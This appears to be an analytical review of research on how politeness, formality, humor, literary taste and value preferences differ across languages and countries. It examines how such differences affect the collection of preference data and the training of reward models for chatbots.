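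People disagree more about how to respond when someone breaks a norm. In *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2021) asked 22,863 people about offenses such as taking too much of a shared resource or listening to music through headphones at a funeral. Participants rated four responses: making an angry remark to the offender, talking to someone else about it, avoiding the offender in future, and doing nothing. In some further scenarios, they also rated physical confrontation.

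Nearly everywhere, people thought worse behavior justified a stronger response, but countries differed on which response was best. An angry remark received the highest average rating in 26 countries, and doing nothing received the highest in the other 31.

In countries where people rated gossip as more appropriate, they tended to rate confrontation as less appropriate. The correlation was −0.50 for the angry remark and −0.72 for physical confrontation. Part of this pattern is an artifact, because Eriksson and colleagues standardized each person's ratings, so anyone who rated one response above their own average had to rate others below it. But they also found that people reported gossiping more often in countries where gossip was rated as more appropriate (a correlation of 0.60).

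More individualistic countries tended to approve more of gossip and less of angry remarks, which doesn't fit the stereotype that individualistic cultures are frank and collectivist ones indirect. These results don't show who would prefer a calm but blunt correction such as "The date is wrong," which is different from an angry remark. But they suggest that directness is not a single trait that a country has more or less of. Even approval of verbal confrontation and approval of physical confrontation were only weakly related (0.14, with a confidence interval that includes zero).

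When a user asks a chatbot what to do about a colleague who takes other people's lunches, one reply might suggest confronting the colleague and another might suggest mentioning it to a coworker. Both replies can be equally polite to the user. If annotators in two countries choose different replies, they may disagree about how to handle the colleague, not about the tone of either reply. A developer should therefore record the directness of the advice separately from the directness of the wording.

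### Polite prompts and polite replies

Much recent research on politeness and language models is about whether being polite to the models helps. For *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) created PLUM, a set of 1,500 prompts split equally between English, Hindi and Spanish. The prompts have five tones, from friendly and deferential through plain commands to two kinds of rudeness. One rude prompt reads "Seriously? You don't already know how quantum entanglement works? Explain it." Mehta and colleagues sent the prompts to five models, either at the start of a conversation or after earlier polite or impolite messages. Software scored the 22,500 replies on eight qualities, including coherence, readability and toxicity.

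No tone worked best in every language. Averaged over the five models, plain commands received the best replies in English (0.63 out of 1), and friendly prompts did slightly worse than the other tones (0.60). In Hindi, deferential prompts did best. In Spanish, the rude version of the quantum entanglement prompt did best with all five models. Mehta and colleagues attribute this to the models having learned Spanish norms of assertiveness.

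That explanation is premature. Several of the scoring tools, including the readability formula and the grammar checker, were developed for English, so the Hindi and Spanish scores are hard to interpret. Even accurate scores would only show how models react to a user's tone, not that Spanish speakers enjoy rude replies or even that they liked the replies that scored best.

For a reward model, the important question is how polite people want the reply to be. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, come closer to answering it, though only for English. Their scenarios resemble the Berlin Wall example, since someone asks for an opinion on a presentation, a song or another piece of work. Each scenario gives the speaker's true opinion, on a scale of zero to three hearts, and usually the speaker's goal, which is to be informative, kind or both.

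In one experiment, models had to choose among short replies such as "It was bad" and "It wasn't terrible." The best models resembled people in many respects. For example, both preferred "It wasn't terrible" when the speaker wanted to be honest and kind about a poor performance. But when the speaker wanted only to be informative, people often chose "It was bad," while models sometimes still chose a softer reply.

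In a second experiment, 156 people and three models wrote their own replies, and another 156 people chose between the replies. They preferred the model's reply 66% of the time. This preference was strongest, at 72%, when the goal was to be informative. The models also hedged more than people did, particularly when the speaker had liked the work and there was little to soften.

The replies that people chose and those they rejected used much the same mix of politeness strategies, and the small difference was not statistically significant, so the data don't support the conclusion that English speakers like hedging. Zhao and Hawkins couldn't determine why people preferred the models' replies. They suggest that some participants may have ignored the stated goal and picked whichever reply sounded nicer.

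Very little direct evidence compares which answers people prefer across languages. The request studies mostly record what people say, and the surveys measure which actions people consider appropriate. Blum-Kulka's participants judged wording, but they rated how polite a request was, not which of two answers they would rather receive. People can recognize that a reply is polite and still prefer a plainer one.

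If people judge corrections as they judge requests, at least Hebrew and English readers should find a conventionally softened correction more polite than one that only hints at the error. Whether they would choose it over a blunt correction is much less certain, and that choice is more likely to vary between countries. Researchers could test this by having native speakers of each language write blunt, softened and hinting versions of the same correction, then collecting politeness ratings and choices from separate groups of readers.

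## Register, humor and literary taste

A translator who softens or sharpens a correction can at least see from the English how blunt the original was. But English uses "you" for both a professor and a child, so a translator into German or Korean has to decide how formally the chatbot should address the listener. Jokes and stories add another difficulty, because readers can understand a translation perfectly and still not enjoy it.

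### Choices that English leaves open

French, German and Spanish have familiar and formal words for "you". The choice depends on age, acquaintance and setting, and the conventions vary between communities. Swedish also has a formal "you", but nearly everyone in Sweden uses the familiar one, even with strangers. A German bank would normally use the formal German word with its customers.

Japanese has at least four ordinary translations of "The teacher came." The verb can be plain (*kita*) or polite toward the listener (*kimashita*), and each form has a version that also shows respect for the teacher (*irasshatta* and *irasshaimashita*). Korean also marks respect for the person being discussed separately from respect for the listener, and its verb endings distinguish more than two levels of politeness toward the listener.

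A translator working into Arabic has to choose between Standard Arabic, the language of news and formal writing, and one of the regional varieties that people speak at home and often use in messages. Standard Arabic may sound stiff in reply to a teenager's joke, but a job application written in Egyptian Arabic would look careless. Educated readers in every Arab country know Standard Arabic, while Egyptian Arabic may sound foreign to a Moroccan.

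Suppose a chatbot writes, "Check the date in your second paragraph." Two German translations are equally faithful:

- *Überprüfe das Datum in deinem zweiten Absatz.* (familiar)
- *Überprüfen Sie das Datum in Ihrem zweiten Absatz.* (formal)

Students using a homework app might give formal address a weight of −1, and so choose the familiar version 73% of the time, while a bank's customers might give it a weight of 1.5 and choose the formal version 82% of the time. Both versions translate the same English sentence, so comparing them with it doesn't show which is better.

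Using different forms of "you" in the two replies distorts the comparison, as mismatched Japanese verb endings do. If the students prefer a softened reply to a blunt one by 0.5 points, they choose it 62% of the time. If only the softened reply then uses the formal "you", it loses a point and they choose it 38% of the time, although they like softness as much as before.

Using the same form in both replies prevents this error, but if every translated pair matches in formality, the data can't show how much formality affects preferences. A reward model trained only on such pairs will still score the two German sentences differently, but the difference will come from its earlier training rather than anyone's judgment. To learn which form readers want, a developer needs some pairs that differ only in register, and has to tell annotators who is talking to whom.

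### Rating whether an answer sounds native

*MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset based on the idea that good style depends on the audience. The idea comes from the sociolinguist Allan Bell, who argued that speakers adjust their style to the people they are addressing or want to resemble. On this view, a range of styles can be "native-like", depending on the audience.

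The researchers wrote prompts in English that specify a situation, such as asking politely for a second helping at a friend's family gathering. Native speakers from each region then translated the prompts and filled in local details. Chatbots wrote two answers to each prompt, and at least three native speakers rated each answer from 1 to 5. This produced 6,423 pairs of answers in 47 language varieties, counting Standard Arabic separately from Egyptian Arabic, and Mexican Spanish separately from the Spanish of Spain.

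Each prompt tests one of four qualities: fluency (grammar, clarity and coherence), tone (whether the answer is helpful, insightful, engaging and fair), localized tone (including formality, humor and cultural fit) or localized factuality (accuracy about the place). The formality guidelines penalize an answer for being either too formal or too informal, so a single weight on "formal" could not represent whether the level of formality fits.

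The raters' agreement on tone looks excellent by one measure and mediocre by another. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.86 for tone, the highest of the four qualities. But only 77% of pairs of tone ratings were within one point of each other, the lowest share of the four. Two people choosing at random from a five-point scale would be that close 52% of the time. For localized tone, alpha was 0.83 and 82% of pairs were within one point.

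This agreement depended a lot on clear instructions. In a pilot, Whitehouse and colleagues rated localized tone in five languages they speak and had trouble agreeing. After they revised the prompts and guidelines, the share of ratings within one point rose from 75% to 84% across those languages, though in Italian it fell from 79% to 71%.

MENLO measures agreement between raters of the same language, and each language's raters read different answers. Germans can agree with one another about the right degree of formality, and so can Koreans, even if the two groups want different degrees. MENLO is good evidence that native speakers can judge register fairly consistently when they know the situation, but it doesn't show that giving register the same weight would suit all 47 varieties.

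### How jokes fail in translation

The pun "I used to be a banker, but I lost interest" works in Spanish because *interés* means both curiosity and what a bank pays on savings. German uses *Interesse* for the first and *Zinsen* for the second, so a faithful German translation is just a remark about changing careers. If German annotators rank it low, that doesn't show that they like puns less than English speakers do, because the translation contains no pun. Substituting a German pun wouldn't show this either, because the two groups would be judging different jokes.

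Other jokes depend on shared knowledge. *Predicting humor effectiveness of robots for human line cutting*, a study of what a robot might say to people who jump a queue, gives the example "If you're not good, Santa won't come." The researchers suggest that this may amuse people in Japan, where Christmas has little religious meaning, but could sound harsh to children in strongly Christian countries and would mean nothing where nobody celebrates Christmas. They did not test this, but the example illustrates how a joke can be translated accurately and still have a different effect.

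It helps to know at which step a joke failed. *The Effects of Humor in the Media*, a review of experiments, says that people first recognize that something is a joke, then understand it, then appreciate it. Only the last step concerns taste, so a developer could ask some local readers to explain the jokes in a model's replies and compare preferences across languages only for jokes that most of them can explain.

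Finally, readers may understand a joke and like it but think it comes at the wrong time. If a user tells a chatbot about spilling soup on a stranger in a restaurant, one reply could make light of it and another could suggest an apology. *Choosing One's Words* (Berrios, Hu and Vaid, 2025) describes an earlier comparison of reactions to such mishaps. Americans found the mishaps more amusing and less embarrassing than Koreans did. Americans were also more likely to say they would make a joke, while Koreans were more likely to say they would apologize or act as if nothing had happened.

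That study also included Korean-English bilinguals, who rated the mishaps as more amusing when the emotion words on the rating scale were in English. The language of a questionnaire can therefore change how funny something seems to bilinguals.

### Making jokes and enjoying them

Much of the cross-cultural research compares China with North America, and it doesn't always measure the same thing as a preference judgment. *To Be or Not To Be Humorous?* (Yue, Jiang and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 121 Canadian and 121 Chinese undergraduates. On a ten-point scale, the Canadians rated the importance of humor at 8.6 on average and the Chinese at 7.6. When asked to name the funniest people they knew of, the Canadians chose friends or relatives 47% of the time, compared with 14% for the Chinese, who mostly named professional entertainers.

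The largest gap, about 1.4 standard deviations, was on a scale of humor appreciation. But that scale includes statements such as "I appreciate those who generate humor", so it partly measures respect for funny people, which is different from enjoying their jokes.

More recent work separates the two better. Dolan (2026), in *Cultural tightness reduces a person's ability to be funny*, reports on six studies by the psychologists Yi Cao, Li-Jun Ji and colleagues. They proposed that people make fewer and weaker jokes in "tight" cultures, which enforce social norms strictly, because a joke usually breaks a norm. The studies had these samples:

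| Participants | Task | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 136 in China, 143 in the United States | Rate their own humor | Chinese rated themselves lower at making jokes, but not significantly lower at enjoying them |
| 150 Chinese and 128 American students | Write captions for two photographs | Raters found the Chinese captions less funny |
| 441 in China, India, Norway, the United States and Australia | Write captions and rate eight jokes | Captions from the three tight cultures were less funny, but ratings of the jokes were only slightly lower |
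| 100 in Germany (tight), 99 in Brazil (loose) | Write captions | German captions were less funny |
| 233 Chinese and 246 American students, in two experiments | Complete jokes after reading about a strict or a relaxed society | In both countries, those who read about the strict society were less funny |

In the second study, native speakers from each country rated their own country's captions, so the Chinese captions may have scored lower only because the Chinese raters were stricter. The last two experiments avoid this problem by comparing people within one country, but reading a story about an imaginary society is very different from growing up in a strict one.

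Annotators read jokes rather than write them, so for preference judgments, the small difference in how people rated the eight jokes matters more than the larger difference in the captions participants wrote. A developer shouldn't assume that Chinese readers want fewer jokes from a chatbot just because Chinese participants made fewer or worse ones.

The groups do differ in which jokes they like. *The Impact of Culture and Social Distance on Humor Appreciation* (Cao, Hou and colleagues, 2023) reports that Chinese participants preferred a joke about distant people to one about people close to them, while Americans showed little such preference. In five studies reported in *Beyond Laughter* (2026), Chinese participants were more likely than Americans to appreciate humor with a deeper meaning. Yue and colleagues cite an experiment in which American students rated sexual and aggressive jokes as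 funnier than Singaporean Chinese students did, while the Singaporeans preferred harmless jokes.

Comparisons of other countries find some common ground. *Is an Ideal Sense of Humor Gendered?* asked people in the United States, Iran and Turkey to describe someone with an ideal sense of humor. People in all three countries mentioned creativity most often, followed by hostility or sarcasm among Americans and humor drawn from real life among Iranians. *Humor styles across 28 countries*, by Schermer, Rogoza and colleagues, surveyed 8,361 people about how they use humor. According to Berrios and colleagues, friendly humor that brings people together typically scored highest everywhere.

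Berrios and colleagues compared 56 native English speakers with 32 native Korean speakers at a university in Texas. The English speakers reported more use of friendly humor and of humor to cope with problems. Neither group identified much with aggressive or self-mocking humor. But the Korean speakers were eight years older on average, so age may explain part of the difference.

### Choosing the funnier joke

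Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues (2026) ran a competition, *SemEval-2026 Task 1*, in which teams built systems to write jokes in English, Spanish and Chinese. The jokes had to use an unlikely pair of words or relate to a recent headline, which made it harder to reuse old jokes. People then chose between two jokes at a time, and the organizers turned their choices into Elo ratings, which work much like Bradley–Terry scores.

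Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with a simple prompt tied for first place in every part of SemEval-2026 Task 1, a joke-writing competition. *RAGthoven at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026) describes a rival system that planned, wrote, criticized and selected its jokes in separate steps. The rival scored 42 points higher than Gemini in Spanish and 36 points lower in English, which corresponds to winning about 56% and 45% of the time. The confidence intervals overlapped, so these gaps are weak evidence that Spanish and English speakers preferred different systems. The systems also wrote new jokes in each language, so the results can't show whether people would rank the same jokes alike.

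Audiences can differ even within one country. *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026) tested how well a model trained on one collection of humor judgments predicted another. A model trained on Reddit data was right 83% of the time on other Reddit data, but only 52% and 51% on two other collections, where guessing would score 50%. A model trained on one of those collections did better on Reddit data (72%), so some of what it learned about humor carried over.

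Language models are a poor substitute for a human audience in judging humor. In *Cards Against LLMs* (2026), five models chose the funniest card in 9,894 rounds of a party game. They agreed with one another substantially more than with people, partly because they favored cards in certain positions. If several models agree that a translated joke is still funny, that may only reflect shared biases.

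### Creative writing in English and Chinese

Literary quality is hard to separate from competence, since a badly written story usually has mistakes too. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate them with WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese preference pairs. The pairs cover 51 kinds of writing, including poems, advertisements, eulogies and fan fiction.

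Two writing teachers drafted the tasks. They kept the English ones culturally neutral and adapted the Chinese ones to the conventions of Chinese writing. Twenty language models wrote five answers to each task. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the answers, which had serious grammatical errors or factual inconsistencies, or ignored the instructions. Trained annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, then scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative. A pair of answers entered the dataset if at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better and their scores differed by at least one point.

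The preferred and rejected answers differed in more than taste. The preferred English answers averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although Ying and colleagues describe the pairs as matched for length. In Chinese, the median rejected answer scored 1, a grade that also covers awkward word choice and rigid templates.

Four reward models that output only a score picked the preferred answer 52.7% of the time on average. Two of them have identical English results in seven of the eight genres, which is probably an error, so the average is approximate. Three reward models that write out their reasoning first averaged about 65%, and the best of these reached 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. Fourteen general-purpose language models acting as judges averaged 53.9%, and none scored above 59% in the "funny" genre in either language. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer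 ones may do better.

Ying and colleagues report no consistent difference between English and Chinese. That is fair for the reward models, some of which did better in Chinese, but 12 of the 14 judges did better in English. The averages were about 55% in English and 52% in Chinese.

Even equal accuracy in English and Chinese would be weak evidence that readers of the two languages share the same taste, because accuracy only measures how well a model matches each language's annotators. Suppose English readers choose ornate prose 80% of the time and Chinese readers choose plain prose 80% of the time. A model that always picks each group's preferred style would be right 80% of the time in both languages, and a model that guesses would be right half the time in both. The same scores could occur if the two groups had identical tastes.

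Bilingual experts checked a sample of pairs to see whether the scoring standards were equivalent, but the tasks, answers and annotators all differed between the languages. A comparison of taste would need both groups to judge the same pieces, in translations that literary readers of each language consider equally good.

### The moral of a story

The closest thing to such a comparison concerns a much smaller piece of writing, the moral of a story. Readers can draw different lessons from the same plot. After reading Aesop's fable of the ant who refuses to feed the grasshopper, one reader might conclude that hard work is rewarded, and another that people with plenty should share.

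In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) took Wikipedia's plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country and language, and machine-translated every summary into all 14 languages. Three people per language wrote a moral for each summary, which gave 588 human morals. Several language models wrote morals for the same summaries.

People who spoke the same language wrote only slightly more similar morals than people who spoke different languages. The difference was about 0.01 on a measure of similarity in meaning that averaged about 0.42 across languages. The study had three morals per summary in each language, so it could easily have missed subtler cultural patterns.

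Wu and Piper then used five of the stories to test which morals readers prefer. Readers in all 14 languages read a story and chose the better of two morals. A human moral could come from the reader's own culture or another one, and could belong to that story or a different one. The survey also paired each of these four kinds with morals by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Readers made more than 2,100 choices in total.

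Readers strongly preferred morals that belonged to the story and slightly preferred those from their own culture. But they preferred GPT-4o's morals to every kind of human moral, even those written for the same story by people from their own culture. Some literary taste is probably shared across cultures, since a single model beat local writers among readers of so many languages.

Each comparison rests on only about 15 choices per language, so the result doesn't show that readers in each language preferred GPT-4o. The comparison may also have favored GPT-4o. Wu and Piper ran every moral through machine translation, even those already in the reader's language, so that local morals would have no advantage in wording. This may have removed some of what made them appealing. They had also replaced about 12% of the original human morals because they looked too much like a model's work, and readers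 might have liked some of those.

Readers may have been responding to polish and generality. Wu and Piper had GPT-4o check each moral for ten basic human values, and it found none in 36% of the morals written by people, compared with 3% of those written by models. For a summary of one Dutch novel, 12 of GPT-4o's 14 morals mentioned justice, while a Czech reader wrote, "Even an old hand can make a mistake."

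A strong preference that readers share across cultures can hide a weaker one for morals from their own culture. Suppose that, in a logistic choice model, readers everywhere give polish a weight of 1 and a moral from their own culture a weight of 0.2. They would choose a polished moral from elsewhere over a rougher local one 69% of the time, but would choose the local one 55% of the time if both were equally polished. In Wu and Piper's data, GPT-4o's morals were more similar across languages than human morals were (0.68 compared with 0.42). Training a chatbot on readers' choices between such morals could therefore make its writing more popular in every language but less varied across languages.

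## Differences between countries compared with differences within them

A user's country or language is useful to a developer only if it helps predict what that user wants. If two Germans disagree about a reply as often as a German and a Brazilian do, separate settings for the two countries will please few extra users.

### Four sources of variation

Take one feature, such as whether an answer uses paragraphs or a list. A person's weight on it can be written as

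weight = average + country + person + setting.

The average covers everyone. The country term is how far a country's mean lies from that average, and the person term is how far someone lies from their own country's mean. The setting term covers the platform, the task and the instructions. The person's choice adds noise, because the Bradley–Terry model gives only the probability of each choice and the same person might choose differently tomorrow.

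Within one setting, the question is how much of the variance in people's weights lies between countries:

country share = variance of country terms / (variance of country terms + variance of person terms).

Suppose the mean weight given to a feature in a user's country is one standard deviation of country means above that of a typical country. If the country share is 5%, the user has a 56% chance of giving the feature more weight than a random person from the typical country. If the share is 60%, the chance is 81%.

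Country can still matter when it explains only a small share of the variation in preferences. If the average preference between two answers is close to zero, a slight difference between two countries can change which answer the majority prefers. The share can also differ from one feature to another. Germans might agree almost completely about when a bank should use the formal "you" but disagree widely about lists.

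In Davani and colleagues' offensiveness ratings, country and region together accounted for about 8% of the variance between raters. That figure describes how severe raters were overall, and severity cancels out when one person compares two answers. For preference judgments, researchers need to estimate how much people vary in the weight they give to different qualities of an answer. This requires many choices from each person, because someone who has made only three can seem to have strong opinions by luck.

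### The same answers in five countries

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, had people in five countries choose among the same translated answers. The survey firm YouGov recruited 3,000 people per country to match the national population in age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 of the 60 prompts, which were everyday requests such as "Help me talk to my mom."

About 70% of the prompts were about two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had found in the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values, such as economic security, to self-expression. Each of these prompts had an answer representing each end of a dimension and a balanced answer. Zhang and colleagues scored each choice 0, 0.5 or 1 and averaged each person's scores.

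The five countries looked much alike, with scores in each centered near "balanced" and spread widely in every direction. The two dimensions separate countries well in the World Values Survey, which asks about God and abortion, but they did not separate them here. Zhang and colleagues suggest that everyday, non-political requests divide countries less. They also left out a few prompts they thought would not transfer, such as one about the SAT, an American college admission test, which may have removed some differences.

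The evidence that countries are similar is stronger than the evidence for the spread within them. Each person saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions, or roughly seven on each if the prompts were evenly split. The main analysis also dropped every choice of the fourth answer, which was the default reply from an ordinary chatbot. Americans had picked that answer 61% of the time, so a typical American had about three choices left per dimension. If everybody picked at random among the three remaining answers, only 26% of people would score exactly "balanced" after three choices, and 37% would score a third or less. Some of the spread must therefore be noise. One could estimate how much by testing how well people's scores on half of their prompts predict their scores on the other half.

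Zhang and colleagues then had 21 language models answer the same prompts in English. Nearly all the models' scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of people scored at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest-scoring models, so most people fell outside the models' range.

Dropping the default answer made sense because it usually leaned toward secular-rational or self-expression values, so keeping it would have given people two options on that side and one on the other. But dropping it also removes the cases where people preferred an ordinary chatbot's reply, so the 41%, which is supposed to measure how well such replies suit people, probably understates the fit. With the default included, scores in all five countries moved toward self-expression but stayed balanced between traditional and secular-rational values.

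The dropped choices also differ clearly between countries. People picked the default 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Random choice would give 25%. If the other three answers were equally attractive, the default's advantage in a choice model would be about 1.5 points in the United States and 0.5 in India. Indian participants may have liked the default less, or they may have chosen more erratically, which would pull every answer toward 25%. Poor translation can't fully explain India's lower figure, because half of the Indian participants read the answers in English.

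The models' answers varied more by language than people's answers varied by country. In Hindi, some models' answers shifted toward traditional and survival values, although the Indian participants' scores looked much like everyone else's. A developer who used the Hindi answers as a guide to what Hindi speakers want would exaggerate how much they differ from other people.

### Preferences that the candidate answers hide

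In the Bradley–Terry model, a feature affects a choice through its weight multiplied by how much the two answers differ on that feature. If the answers never differ on it, the product is always zero. Weights of 5 and −5 then fit the choices equally well, and collecting more such choices won't help determine the weight.

Developers usually draw the candidate answers independently, from one model or several. When Zhang and colleagues did this, a set of four contained at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time, averaged across models, and at least one survival-oriented answer 30% of the time. If each answer had a 4% chance of being traditional, about 15% of sets would contain one. Using more models helps little if they all favor similar values, and making a model's word choice more random does not reliably vary the values it expresses.

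To remedy this, they asked one model to write four answers at once "that represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because each answer in the set makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented one to 53%.

To test whether this helps training, they took prompts from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), had GPT-4o pick the candidate answer that best expressed a given value, and trained two Llama models on those picks. After training with one common method, GPT-4o judged the smaller model's answers more traditional than its original ones 56% of the time when the candidates came independently from 21 models, and 81% of the time when they came from a single model and were deliberately different. Because GPT-4o both made the choices and graded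 the results, the experiment shows that the preference became learnable, but not that any person holds it.

Zhang and colleagues used the same technique to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the five countries. In this dataset, Movva and colleagues found a drawback to forcing answers to differ. Emphasizing environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of being chosen by 34 percentage points, although most of the annotators placed themselves in the political center or on the left. In the examples, sustainability was irrelevant to what the user asked. Someone who wanted ideas for a formal outfit got advice on renting clothes, and a beginner who wanted to build a website got a paragraph about renewable energy. The request for diverse values probably produced these answers. A reward model trained on the choices could learn to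 score answers about sustainability low even when users ask about it.

Writing pairs of answers to differ on a feature also makes that feature look more important than it is in ordinary use. Religion will explain many more choices if every pair differs in religious content than if one pair in twenty does, even if people care about religion just as much in both cases. Zhang and colleagues' survey therefore can't show how often such values determine which answer people prefer among those chatbots normally give.

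### One feature in different settings

Movva and colleagues looked for features in preference data without listing them beforehand. They converted each answer in a pair into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracted one list from the other. A small neural network learned to describe each difference with about four of 32 recurring features. A language model named each feature from examples, and the researchers kept only the names that predicted where the feature appeared in new pairs. They then estimated how each feature affected people's choices, holding answer length constant. These features captured about two thirds of a conventional reward model's improvement over guessing.

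Applying the method to several datasets shows how much preferences depend on the setting. The split over jokes between Reddit and HH-RLHF is one example. Arena's visitors strongly preferred an informal, expressive tone, but in PRISM it was the most disliked of the features that Movva and colleagues compared across datasets. Reddit users liked answers that took a critical stance and stressed bad consequences, but Community Alignment annotators did not.

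Movva and colleagues removed the non-English prompts, but the datasets differ in almost everything else. Reddit's choices are upvotes on other people's comments, Arena's visitors typed whatever they liked, and PRISM's participants were encouraged to discuss values and controversies. A setting term estimated from such data therefore mixes the effects of the platform, the prompts and the kind of person who takes part.

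Differences in how developers collect judgments can easily be mistaken for differences between cultures. If a developer had collected English judgments the way HH-RLHF did and Hindi judgments the way Arena did, Hindi speakers would have seemed to care less about harm, because Arena's visitors voted against refusals.

Those votes also affect a model trained on them. Movva and colleagues trained a small reward model on Arena data and tested whether it picked the safe answer from four. It did so 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. After they reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs that most clearly set a refusal against an unsafe answer, it picked the safe answer 46.2% of the time and did about as well as before on other tests.

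### How much annotators differ

Community Alignment has enough judgments per annotator to separate lasting differences between people from noise. Movva and colleagues gave each annotator a separate weight on a feature. They assumed these weights follow a normal distribution and estimated its mean and standard deviation, allowing for the uncertainty in each annotator's weight.

| Feature | Mean weight | Standard deviation between annotators | Annotators leaning the other way |
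| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paragraphs instead of a list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 18% |
| Practical suggestions instead of ethical or social critique | 0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| Emphasis on sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |
| Emphasis on outdoor activities | −0.02 | 0.07 | 39% |

The 18% is Movva and colleagues' estimate, and the other percentages follow from the same normal distribution. Such percentages can mislead, as in the last row, where annotators are almost evenly split over outdoor activities but hardly any of them care much.

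Annotators differ most in how they weigh paragraphs. A one-standard-deviation increase in this feature cuts the odds that an average annotator chooses an answer by about 31%. It cuts them by 55% for an annotator whose weight on the feature is one standard deviation below average, and makes almost no difference for one whose weight is one standard deviation above. But learning an annotator's own weight from up to 16 conversations improved predictions of their other choices by only about 1%, so most choices evidently depend on something else or on chance.

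These standard deviations pool annotators from different countries, so they include any differences between countries. Movva and colleagues tested for those separately and found five features whose effect varied with country:

- writing drafts in loose prose, without an outline or letter template
- promoting traditional, cautious choices that respect authority
- recommending gradual preparation before acting
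- emphasizing sustainability
- avoiding technology-based solutions

The preference for paragraphs over lists is not on this list, but it did vary with age, education and gender. Preferences about cultural and spiritual reflections varied with politics and education but not detectably with country. So at least some of the disagreement within countries is about values and is not just noise.

The tests give only p-values, which don't show how large the country differences are. For example, loose prose is the feature with the strongest statistical evidence of a country difference, and its weight has a standard deviation of 0.22 between annotators. With two national groups of equal size, country would account for 5% of the variance if their mean weights differed by 0.1, and 46% if they differed by 0.3.

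The regressions behind the p-values treat each annotator's choices as independent, so a few prolific annotators with strong tastes could make their whole country look different. Zhang and colleagues also assigned French, Italian and Brazilian annotators to their own languages, so removing non-English prompts probably left mostly Americans and those Indians who worked in English. The five features may therefore describe a difference between these two groups rather than among five countries.

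### Topics, regions and demographic groups

PRISM covers more countries but is less controlled. In late 2023, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, born in 75 countries, to hold 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants wrote their own prompts and rated up to four replies to the first prompt in each conversation on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

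The ranking of the models varied by region. Compared with the overall ranking, one of Google's models fell four places among participants in the United States, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven places in Africa. But rankings also varied by topic. One model did well in conversations about controversies and poorly in those where people could talk about anything, and another did the opposite. Americans asked about abortion more often than participants in any other region, so regional differences in ratings may partly reflect what people asked about.

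Chance also affects how models rank. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the top ten models were nearly tied. If a model's rank shifts by a few places in a regional group, that is therefore weak evidence that preferences differ by region.

Disagreement within a country is easier to see. In the American sample, the most popular model would be the favorite only 45% of the time when shown with three others picked at random. Preferences also differed among participants who happened to ask nearly the same question, such as the seven religious and seven non-religious people who asked whether God exists. However, each person saw replies from a different random selection of models, so they weren't always judging the same answers.

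Before the conversations, participants rated the importance of several qualities in a model from 0 to 100. Ratings for factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. Ratings for reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26. The smaller spread for factuality fits the hypothesis that people share a preference for correct answers, but scores near the top of a scale have less room to vary. The ratings correlated only weakly with what participants said had mattered in the conversations.

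Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, compared how Americans and Germans rated the same material. The 1,095 participants each rated five chatbot answers on gender-related topics for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. A native speaker checked the machine translation of the answers into German. The statistical model included country, gender, age, politics and ethnicity, and allowed for differences between individual raters and between answers.

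With country and the other characteristics held constant, men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. Given the type of statistical model, these percentages probably refer to odds rather than points on the scale. The Black participants were presumably mostly American, so ethnicity and country partly overlap.

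Someone's group is still a weak predictor of their ratings. Among women, men, liberals, conservatives, Black participants and White participants, agreement on toxicity within each group ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Because people rated one answer at a time, some of the differences between groups may come from how harshly people rate, which would not affect their choices between two answers.

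Ali and colleagues also trained seven models on different versions of the toxicity ratings. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on their measure, compared with 0.158 for a majority vote and 0.039 for keeping only answers on which all raters agreed. They conclude that disagreement carries useful information. The amount of training data could also explain some of the gap, because a majority vote turns about three ratings into one and requiring full agreement throws out most of the answers.

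### How well country predicts a person's preference

Country seems to be a poor proxy for which values an individual wants expressed in everyday answers. The best evidence is that the five countries in Zhang and colleagues' survey had similar averages, each based on thousands of people. However, nobody in these studies has reported how much of the variation in the weight people give these values is explained by country, so we can't yet say how poor a proxy it is. Country is a better guide when nearly everyone in it needs the same thing, such as the right emergency number.

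The effect of language is hard to separate from the effect of country. In the survey, everyone who read Italian lived in Italy and everyone who read Portuguese lived in Brazil. India allows a comparison within one country, because half of the participants there read Hindi and half read English. But they chose which language to read, and Indians who choose English probably differ from those who choose Hindi in schooling and income.

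These results also do not settle whether preferences about politeness, directness or formality depend on country, because the survey's answers differed in values. Two countries could be equally divided over religion while their people differ in how gently they like to be corrected.

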